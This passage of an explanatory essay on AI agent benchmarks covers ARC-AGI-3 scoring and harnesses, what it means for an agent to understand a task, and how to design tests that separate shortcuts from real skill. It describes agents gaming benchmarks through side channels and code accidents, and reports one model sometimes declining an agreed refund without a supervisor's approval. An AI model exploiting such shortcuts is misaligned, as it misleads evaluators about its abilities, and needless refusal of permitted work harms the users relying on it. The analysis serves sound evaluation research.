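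To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper describes the effect on scores as negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. That is true for the level itself, but a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, on which it might have done better.

### From below 1% to 100%

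The table gives official scores from 2026. Its two columns use different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
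|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

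The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from results the foundation released on 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The agents tested in March could have had a little success despite their scores. In a game with six levels, the first carries 1/21 of the weight, so an agent that finished only the first level of every such game, using three times the baseline's actions, would score about 0.5%. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, a small network with no language model had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those, so its score came largely from efficient trial and error. The games were different, so this doesn't prove that the network was better than the models of March 2026, but an agent can clearly earn a low score on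 such games without any grasp of their rules.

The harness matters so much because an agent has to remember what it has learned. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to interpret the game again at every move, using brief notes and a partial record of its earlier actions. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

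François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that general settings open to all of a company's customers are fair, while harnesses built for the benchmark are not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they reported these and the cost. The foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses, so readers still have to check which one a score comes from. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

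Smaller systems have also improved. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 competition, in which entries run offline. An entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

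### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares the number of actions taken by Astra and by people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison covers only levels that Astra completed, which would make an agent that finished only the easy ones look more efficient than it is. But Astra scored 98.6% in this run, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed, so Astra must have completed nearly all the levels.

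RHAE can't show much of this advantage because its scores are capped. An agent that takes half as many actions as the baseline would score 4 on a level if level scores weren't capped at 1.15, and no game can score more than 100%. The difference between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is therefore almost no evidence of which is more efficient. The raw action counts would be more useful for comparing them.

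Astra's notes give some idea of what it had learned. In the game s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend and shorten them. In another test, the foundation let Astra write and run code while playing tu93, a maze with guards. Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. That program is better evidence than a low action count that Astra was working with rules, because an agent that only repeats successful moves has no predictions to check. However, both games are public, so Astra may have come across them in training.

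The foundation found that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected efficiency to separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games. If that pattern holds, counting completed levels would rank the leading models in much the same order as RHAE, and action counts would mainly help identify systems that win by brute force.

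### Why count actions at all

The theory behind the benchmark comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. High skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can reach it by recalling what it memorised in training. A better test is how much experience the system needs to master an unfamiliar task. If two players both learn to win every time, but one works out the rules in ten moves and the other in a thousand, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

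*ARC-AGI-3* measures experience in actions. A system that tries everything blindly uses many actions, so it scores low. A system that uses fewer actions also uses less data and, where actions can do damage, takes less risk. Unlike processor time, actions can be counted for both people and machines.

The count includes both the actions an agent uses to learn a game and those it uses to win it. To estimate how many actions learning takes, the foundation compares the best first attempts by people with the fewest actions that a player who already understood the game would need. The same comparison could help detect leaks in agents' results. If an agent matched this minimum throughout a game it had supposedly never seen, it would have explored almost nothing, which would suggest that it already knew the game.

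### Whom the baseline represents

When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. It recorded 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. OpenAI estimated from the same kind of records that the average tester would score 48%. The baseline is much higher because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level. Only two of twelve players completed the last level of the game sp80, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for that level.

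The foundation's documentation accurately describes the baseline as typical *proficient* performance, so an agent with a score of 60% may be doing better than the average person who took the test. People might also have done better with different incentives. Testers got $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using fewer actions. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people seem to have given up early. Models aren't told how they are scored either.

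Squaring the ratio makes scores harder to interpret. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level with three times the baseline's actions scores 11%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. For most practical purposes, the slower agent would be more useful. The foundation squares the ratio because an unsquared one would give half marks for taking twice as many actions as people, and so would not separate near-human play clearly enough from much worse play. That makes sense for a measure of learning efficiency, but the resulting score is not a success rate.

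### Thinking costs no actions

An agent can reason for an hour before each move without losing any points. If it has written a program that simulates the game, it can also try thousands of moves there without any of them counting as actions. The simulation only helps if the agent has already worked out the rules, so this isn't quite the brute force that RHAE is meant to penalise. But it still gives agents an advantage over the human testers, who had neither a notepad nor a computer to write programs on.

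In its September analysis, ARC Prize replied that cost reflects the computing an agent used, while the number of actions reflects how much experience of the game it needed. The foundation reports both. Measured by cost, Astra was much less efficient than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

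More reasoning wasn't the main cause of Astra's success, though. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% on "none" but only 17.5% on "low". This may be because, without hidden reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward.

### Practice on similar games

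RHAE counts only the actions in the test, so it also leaves out any practice beforehand. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need fewer actions in the test games. By Chollet's definition, this practice is part of the experience the model needed.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, which were puzzles about coloured grids. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the hidden games different from the public ones. It also limits its official leaderboard to models not specially prepared for the benchmark, although outsiders can't easily check how a model was trained.

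With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden, semi-private ones. Familiarity with the public games could explain the gap, but so could difficulty, because the public games are easier by design. People's completion rates on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

Scores from custom harnesses on the public games are harder still to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, so part of the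 improvement may come from the public games being easier.

To test whether custom harnesses work on new games, the foundation hired researchers to build them using three public games, then ran them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness helped with at least one new game.

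## When using a pattern counts as understanding the task

Under Chollet's definition, a player is intelligent if it needs few actions to master an unfamiliar game. Whether an agent understands a particular task is a separate question. Suppose an agent always looks for bowls in cabinets and finds most of them quickly. Whether it understands its task depends on what "understanding" means, and researchers' work suggests at least four answers. Understanding could mean using the rule the designers intended, using any structure the task contains, or still succeeding when the task's superficial details change. A fourth answer is that it may not matter whether we call this understanding, as long as people keep their bowls in cabinets in the homes where the agent will work.

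### Using the intended rule

Geirhos and colleagues repeat another researcher's anecdote about rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be using slight differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do it. The anecdote shows why the intended rule matters, because the rats had learned something real about the maze, but their success was not evidence of colour vision.

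*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models succeed with an unintended rule. The models were tested on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to give both the answer and their rule.

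In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the arbitrary numbers that label their colours, and removed the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers and got the right answer.

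With Python tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures and might also have used number tricks if they had seen numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. The three models tested date from 2025, so the percentages may be out of date.

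Whether the agent that looks in cabinets passes depends, as with shortcuts, on what the test is for. It passes in ALFWorld, whose designers wanted agents to know where things usually are, but it would fail if someone used the same games to test whether an agent reads its observations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but once designers say which skill they mean, whether an agent has it is a question of fact.

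### Using whatever structure is there

A tiny, almost invisible change to a photograph can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples and had often treated them as a sign of faulty networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data that predict the right label well but that people don't notice. Networks trained only on these patterns could still classify ordinary pictures well. On this account, adversarial examples result from a mismatch between the patterns that predict labels in the data and the patterns people think should count.

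Ilyas and colleagues wrote about image features, but the argument also applies to understanding. If a system has found what predicts success and uses it, people who object that it should have used something else may only be expressing a human preference. Beger and colleagues agree that people sometimes want unfamiliar patterns from AI, for example in research on proteins.

Others doubt that the patterns are as real as this suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, which requires that a network be able to learn good general representations from a useful feature alone. It concludes that these features fail the test. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are aspects of the world or artefacts. It also describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would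 give to many adversarial images, so people can detect at least some of what the networks respond to.

The agent that looks in cabinets easily meets this standard. So do the list-reading version of Chen and Chen's script and an agent that exploits an accident in the simulator's code by always opening the highest-numbered cabinet. Each has found structure in the game and uses it well. We can consistently say that all three understand the task if "the task" means the game exactly as the software runs it, but hardly anyone building a household robot means that.

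### Succeeding when the surface changes

Many philosophers think of understanding as seeing how the parts of a subject fit together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) builds on this tradition and distinguishes understanding from collecting facts. It cites the philosophers Hills and De Regt for the idea that someone who understands can deal with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different.

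A benchmark can test for understanding by presenting one idea in many forms. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside versus outside. The puzzles for each concept vary in complexity and abstraction, so a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on all of them.

Pattern matching alone is sometimes enough to succeed on new cases. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out what those limits are. They call two pieces of input functionally k-equivalent if they have appeared in at least k shared contexts and led to the same result in every one. For example, suppose k = 3 and an agent has seen three kitchens, each with its mugs and bowls in the same cabinet. The agent can then treat "mug" and "bowl" as interchangeable. If it sees a bowl in cabinet 2 of a fourth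 kitchen, it can guess that the mugs are there too.

Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs that a learner can reach from its training examples by chains of such swaps. They trained small GPT-2 models on made-up symbols whose combinations followed random tables. Within the coverage, the models did better on new inputs when more shared contexts supported the swaps. Outside it, their accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty. No learner could have done better there, because the unseen entries in the tables were random. The result shows where the training examples stop providing evidence about the answer, and that a model can handle many unseen combinations by swapping familiar parts.

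To apply this standard to the bowl agent, we have to decide what counts as the surface. If someone renames the cabinets "cupboards", the agent should still find the bowls. If someone moves the bowls to a drawer, a person who understood kitchens would probably also try the cabinets first, so looking there first doesn't count against the agent. It has coped with the change if it then tries the drawers instead of reopening the cabinets.

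### Asking only where the pattern holds

A company that sells household robots needs to know where its customers keep their bowls, and it can find this out without deciding what the robot understands. Bell and Wang, who judge correlations by the situation, come closest to this position. Of the 287 papers they analysed, 126 objected that a correlation wouldn't hold on new data, which was the most common objection. Only 53 objected that a person wouldn't use it. A paper could raise both objections.

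By this standard, the agent's habit of looking for bowls in cabinets is good in a home where bowls are kept there and useless in TEACh's random layouts. The standard doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, so anyone can apply it by counting how many bowls are in cabinets. But nobody can do that for every future home. Customers move, rearrange their kitchens and ask for things no one tested, and then it matters whether the agent can rely on anything besides the habit.

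### Questions after the task

A simple way to check more than whether an agent succeeded is to ask it about the environment it has just worked in. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (January 2026) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, using a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text-game environments, with three to twenty rooms each, and 224 tasks that would lead an agent through as much of each environment as possible. Afterwards, the agent answered questions (1,967 in all) about where things were, which rooms connected and in which direction, which key fitted which lock, and whether doors and boxes were locked or open.

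The Task Success Rate is the share of tasks completed, and the Environment Understanding Score is the share of quiz questions answered correctly. The scores below, in percent, are for agents given their full history.

| Model | Task success | Quiz, all questions | Quiz, locations | Quiz, locked or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 27.58 |
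| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 35.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 43.65 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks and did worst on the quiz, while Qwen3-32B did the opposite. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows about its environment. They also found that GLM-4.6's task success fell sharply in larger environments while its quiz score stayed fairly stable.

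Both findings may partly reflect how the quiz scores questions that an agent can't answer. If an agent never entered the kitchen, the method fairly marks a question about the kitchen as unanswerable. But the score is a percentage of all the questions, so an agent seems to earn a point for recognising that it can't know the answer. An agent that explored so little that 80 of 100 questions were unanswerable could score 80% just by saying so each time. Qwen3-32B failed more tasks, so it probably saw less and had more unanswerable questions. With an added memory system called A-MEM, it completed only 18.30% of the tasks but got 60.29% on the quiz, the highest quiz score in the study. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much the agents knew.

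Even a perfect quiz would measure something other than understanding of the task, because an agent that goes straight to the right cabinet can put a bowl away without knowing what is in the fridge.

### Drawn to a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a familiar clue stops being useful. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had to move one square at a time to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key.

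The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. That seems likely, although someone who has played many games might pick up the key too.

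The same model's performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. If they had tested only these changes, the model would have seemed to respond only to what mattered for the task. Its habit showed up only when they made a change that removed the reason for it. The bowl agent should be tested with the same kind of change, for example by filling the cabinets with books and putting the bowls on a shelf in plain view.

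### Recognising a rule and following it

An agent that can state a rule may still not use it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with rock-paper-scissors. Some players chose at random with fixed probabilities, and others followed a simple rule, such as copying the opponent's previous move. The models read a record of up to 1,000 rounds and had to pick each player's strategy from a list. In a further test, the models continued the game as both players.

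Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true history at each step and asked only for the next move, so that errors from earlier in a long game wouldn't affect the result. The table shows how often the models got the next move right.

| Model | Games in which it had named the player correctly | All games |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
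| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Anyone who knows that a player copies the last move can predict the next one every time, but GPT-5-mini was wrong in three cases out of ten even after it had correctly recognized the pattern. The records contained enough evidence to identify every player, since a simple statistical program did so. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

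A model can match how often a player makes each move without having learned the player's rule. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors copies the opponent's last move, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The copier will play each move about as often as the opponent does. A model that picks moves at random with these frequencies will match the copier's totals, but it will predict the copier's move only 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found 282 cases in which a model had recovered the wrong strategy, and in 41.8% of them the overall frequencies were still almost exactly right.

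The gap between stating a pattern and using it also appears outside games. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even after doing so they often failed to classify, produce or edit examples correctly. Beger and colleagues found the same gap when models saw the puzzles as pictures. In that setting, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29.2%, so accuracy alone would have underestimated how often it had grasped the rule.

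A model can work out the right choice and still not make it, which *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls the knowing-doing gap. The paper measures this gap in a game of choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The model writes out a calculation of which option to try, and the researchers check both the calculation and the choice. In longer tasks, it is harder to tell whether an agent acted badly because it didn't know something. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) therefore compares agents with an ideal decision-maker that has only the information they have. If the ideal decision-maker could also see facts hidden from the agents, the comparison would count their ignorance as a failure to act on what they knew.

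Conversely, some models in the rock-paper-scissors study followed the right rule at least as often as they named the right player. A quiz would underestimate what such models had learned, just as asking Chun and Jiang's participants about the repeated screens underestimated what they had learned.

### Looking inside the model

If an agent's words and actions can both mislead, it may help to look at the numbers inside the network. One reason is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that behaves intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous table. No conversation would expose it, but few people would say that it understands anything.

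Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found that two kinds of training can produce models that work very differently inside. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on text about 4 × 4 grids whose squares had random two-letter names. One model learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another read a walk that visited each square once and had to write the shortest path between two squares.

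The model trained on exploration predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on larger, 5 × 5 grids. The model trained on paths was perfect at its own task but found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge of a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite edge. Predicting one step is much easier than planning a whole path, so the internal evidence matters more than comparing these scores.

The researchers could read each square's coordinates from the exploring model's middle layers. They then erased the model's internal record of past directions at each of its twelve layers in turn. On loops of four or more steps, erasing the record in early layers ruined the predictions, but erasing it at the eighth layer or later made no difference. By then, the model had evidently combined the moves into a position on something like a map. The path-trained model depended on the directions through all its layers.

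Even the exploring model used a shortcut when it had seen only two or three steps, tending to predict a return to the previous square. A third model, fine-tuned from the path-trained one on random walks, found 78% of the edge-to-edge paths without developing the same kind of map. Better performance on new grids therefore doesn't prove that a model has a map, and a model that has one may still use shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz expect simple tricks and more sophisticated mechanisms to coexist in large models.

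Researchers usually look for such maps with a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from the network's internal state. Arghal and colleagues used one to reconstruct the grid as GPT-OSS-20B represented it. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many were sensible moves based on an imprecise map. Some would match by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is good.

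A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so Beckmann and Queloz adopt the requirement that a genuine representation must play a causal role in behaviour. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour, but such an extreme change is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

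For spatial maps, the causal evidence is weaker. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B on a similar grid. They could read from its internal state how settled it was on a move, but editing that state to favour a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit. When they instead added a sentence to the model's written reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it had been almost certain of another. Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information in its internal state, only that these edits don't control its choice of move.

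They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and walked into it anyway. The model gave these reports in answer to separate questions about the same grid, so it may have noticed the wall only when asked. The three cases were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

A model can answer questions poorly even when probes can decode the relevant information from it. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on English questions about relative positions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49% right and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 4%, although probes could read the positions about equally well from both. The questions were multiple choice, and random guessing would probably have scored about 25%, so Llama's 4% looks more like trouble with the answer format than a lack of spatial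 information.

### The same tests for people

People would fail some of these tests too. If someone moves the bowls in a shared kitchen, the other residents will probably go to the old cabinet for a few days, and many of them wouldn't know what else was in it. We wouldn't conclude that they don't understand kitchens, because they look elsewhere as soon as they find the cabinet empty. They rely on habit to save effort, but they can search for the bowls when it fails.

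Educators call this problem surface learning. Geirhos and colleagues imagine Bob, who memorizes a history chapter and does better in a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who loves the subject. The exam alone would suggest that Bob understands more. An examiner who doubts this can ask a question the chapter doesn't answer, and the same method works for an agent.

People and models still differ when held to the same standard. People gave fewer unintended rules in ConceptARC, and they did better on boards that followed a rule than on matched boards that didn't, while Kumar and colleagues' networks mostly did the opposite. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings but are affected much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. These are differences of degree, though, and a standard for understanding that excluded all habitual behaviour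 would exclude most of what people do at home.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

The table applies the four standards to three agents that all find bowls quickly in a simulator.

| Agent | Intended rule | Any structure | Surface changes | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries cabinets first, then everywhere else | Depends on what the test is for | Passes | Passes | Passes where bowls are usually in cabinets |
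| Opens the highest-numbered cabinet because of an accident in the code | Fails | Passes | Fails if the numbers change | Fails in real homes |
| Finds the bowl in the list of permitted actions | Fails | Passes | Passes in new rooms, fails without the list | Passes only if the software supplies a list |

People who disagree about whether the agent that exploits the accident understands its task are disagreeing only about the word "understands". Everyone can accept that the agent finds every bowl in the simulator and will do no better than chance in a real kitchen. One person might say that it understands the simulator but not kitchens, and another might refuse to use the word at all, but both can describe the agent completely.

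Other disagreements are about facts. Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules as less general than intended ones. Someone who thinks all predictive structures are equally good should expect a rule based on colour numbers to work just as well on new puzzles. Giving the colours different numbers would test this, and the researchers' preliminary experiments on the original ARC puzzles and their successors suggest that models depend on the usual numbering. An experiment could also show whether bowls are in cabinets in a given town, and whether the agent tries the drawers next.

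No real agent has a table that covers every situation, as Blockhead's is supposed to, and a rule that works in one set of kitchens may fail in the next. Asking how an agent finds bowls is therefore a way to predict what it will do in a kitchen where nobody has tested it. If an agent did have a complete table, the only remaining question would be whether to call its behavior understanding, and it seems that no experiment could settle that.

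## How to design a benchmark that separates the explanations

A benchmark can settle factual disagreements about how an agent succeeds if it includes conditions in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. In an invented example, a room has ten closed drawers in a row, numbered 1 to 10. One of them contains a key, and a printer stands beside one of them. Opening a drawer takes one step, and the episode ends when the agent opens the drawer with the key.

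Before the test, the agent practises in 350 rooms, each with its own name. In all of them, the key is in the drawer beside the printer. The printer stands beside drawer 1 in half of the rooms, drawer 2 in a fifth and drawer 3 in a tenth. The remaining rooms are split equally between the other seven drawers. An agent could do well by remembering where the key was in each named room, by trying the drawers in order of how often they held the key, or by looking for the printer.

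### Decide which patterns should help

Designers should first write down which regularities the agent may use. If the drawer task tests rule learning, the intended solution is to look for the printer, and relying on drawer frequencies is a shortcut. If it tests whether an agent benefits from experience, either method is acceptable. This decision doesn't rule out any explanation by itself, but designers need it to judge whether an explanation counts against the agent. Writing it down takes almost no work, though it limits what they can claim a high score means.

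### Run simple programs

Three short programs serve as baselines in new rooms. One that opens drawers at random takes 5.5 steps on average, one that opens them in order of frequency takes 2.6, and one that goes to the printer takes 1. An agent that averages 2.6 steps has therefore given no evidence that it noticed the printer. Chen and Chen's Patrol script was a baseline of this kind for ALFWorld.

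A program that does nothing can be a useful baseline. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such a program passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The program could pass because some customers ask for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring for those tasks only checked that the database stayed the same. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included a result for a trivial agent.

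A lookup table is another simple baseline. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined tests of guards, which are models that approve or block another agent's actions. For one dataset, they built a table of which tools usually appeared in unsafe actions. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.901 when the table was built from the same domains as the test and 0.495 when it was built from other domains. Most tools appeared in only one domain, so the second table often had no entry for the tool being tested. A guard could therefore score well by memorising tool names when the test uses domains it has already seen, though this doesn't show that any real guard does so.

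Scripts take days rather than months to write, and they cost almost nothing to run. If a script matches the agent's score, the score is not evidence that the agent has any skill the script lacks, though the agent may still have one.

### Close the side channels

Suppose the software names each room after the random number that generated it, and the last digit happens to match the key's drawer. An agent could then ignore both the printer and the frequencies. Removing the digit rules out this explanation, but designers also need to know how much it mattered. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, distinguish three questions: whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether this raised the score. For the last, they calculate

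gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

By this measure, false entries in ALFWorld's action list lowered the score of the list-reading version of Patrol by 81 points and that of the trained agent GiGPO-7B by only 8, because the agent could use the descriptions instead. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. They could calculate a gap only where they had a score to compare with, so these figures don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

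Tasks that span several episodes can leak their answers in less obvious ways. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests whether agents act on facts from earlier sessions. In one episode, for example, a customer agrees on a refund but tells the agent not to pay it yet. A later episode requires the agent to pay the agreed amount. A leak check during task generation confirms that the amount appears in neither the later episode's prompt nor the starting database. In the first experiments, agents without memory solved none of these tasks in any of the nine combinations of subject and difficulty, so the check seems to have worked.

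Early trials had revealed another leak. Some agents paid the refund immediately, so the later episode began with its goal already met. Mishra and Mishra therefore switched to change-based scoring, which counts an episode as a success only if its goal goes from unmet to met during the episode. Of 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the goal met and counted as failures. This is a little harsh, since an agent can't succeed in those episodes, but 22 are too few to matter.

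Closing a side channel can also remove something the agent needs, as when ALFWorld agents lost the exact wording of the commands. A control in which success should be easy can detect this. Mishra and Mishra gave agents the complete record of earlier episodes, and on tasks with a revised refund, all three of their main models scored 100%. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not one of the three, scored only 75%. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes declined to pay without a supervisor's approval, which would have looked like a memory failure without this control.

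### Change the pattern in several ways

The drawer test now has five conditions to compare. The table gives the average number of steps for four kinds of agent. The memoriser opens drawers at random in a room it doesn't know. The frequency-user always goes from drawer 1 to drawer 10. The rule-learner starts beside the printer and then opens the other drawers at random.

| Condition | Memoriser | Frequency-user | Rule-learner | No pattern |
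|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same instance: a practice room again | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| New instance, same rule | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Matched control: usual drawer frequencies, printer anywhere | 5.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Random: key and printer both anywhere | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Reversed: key in the mirror-image drawer | 5.5 | 8.4 | 6 | 5.5 |

All conditions except the first use new rooms. In the reversed condition, the printer appears in its usual places, but the key is in drawer 10 if the printer is beside drawer 1, in drawer 9 if it is beside drawer 2, and so on. These figures are for agents that have not yet had time to adapt.

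If an agent is fast in new rooms, its speed can't come from having memorised rooms. New rooms are easy to produce if software generates them. The matched control distinguishes use of the rule from use of the frequencies, as Kumar and colleagues' matched boards were designed to do. This control is harder to build for realistic tasks, because designers have to know which statistics to preserve. In the random condition, no strategy can average fewer than 5.5 steps, so an agent that does is using information the designers didn't mean to provide. The reversed condition shows how much relying on a pattern slows an agent when the pattern no longer holds. If the agent plays many reversed rooms in a row, the condition also shows how quickly it adapts. A poor result in reversed rooms can simply mean that the agent is unused to them.

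Mishra and Mishra's results show that changing the pattern in a task can expose an agent's weakness. An agent that looked up relevant passages from earlier episodes solved 90–100% of tasks, depending on the subject, when each task depended on a single fact that stayed the same. It solved 35–70% when facts were revised along the way, because it often retrieved old and new values together. An agent whose notes were rewritten after every episode solved 70–100% of the tasks with revised facts.

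### Read a mixed result

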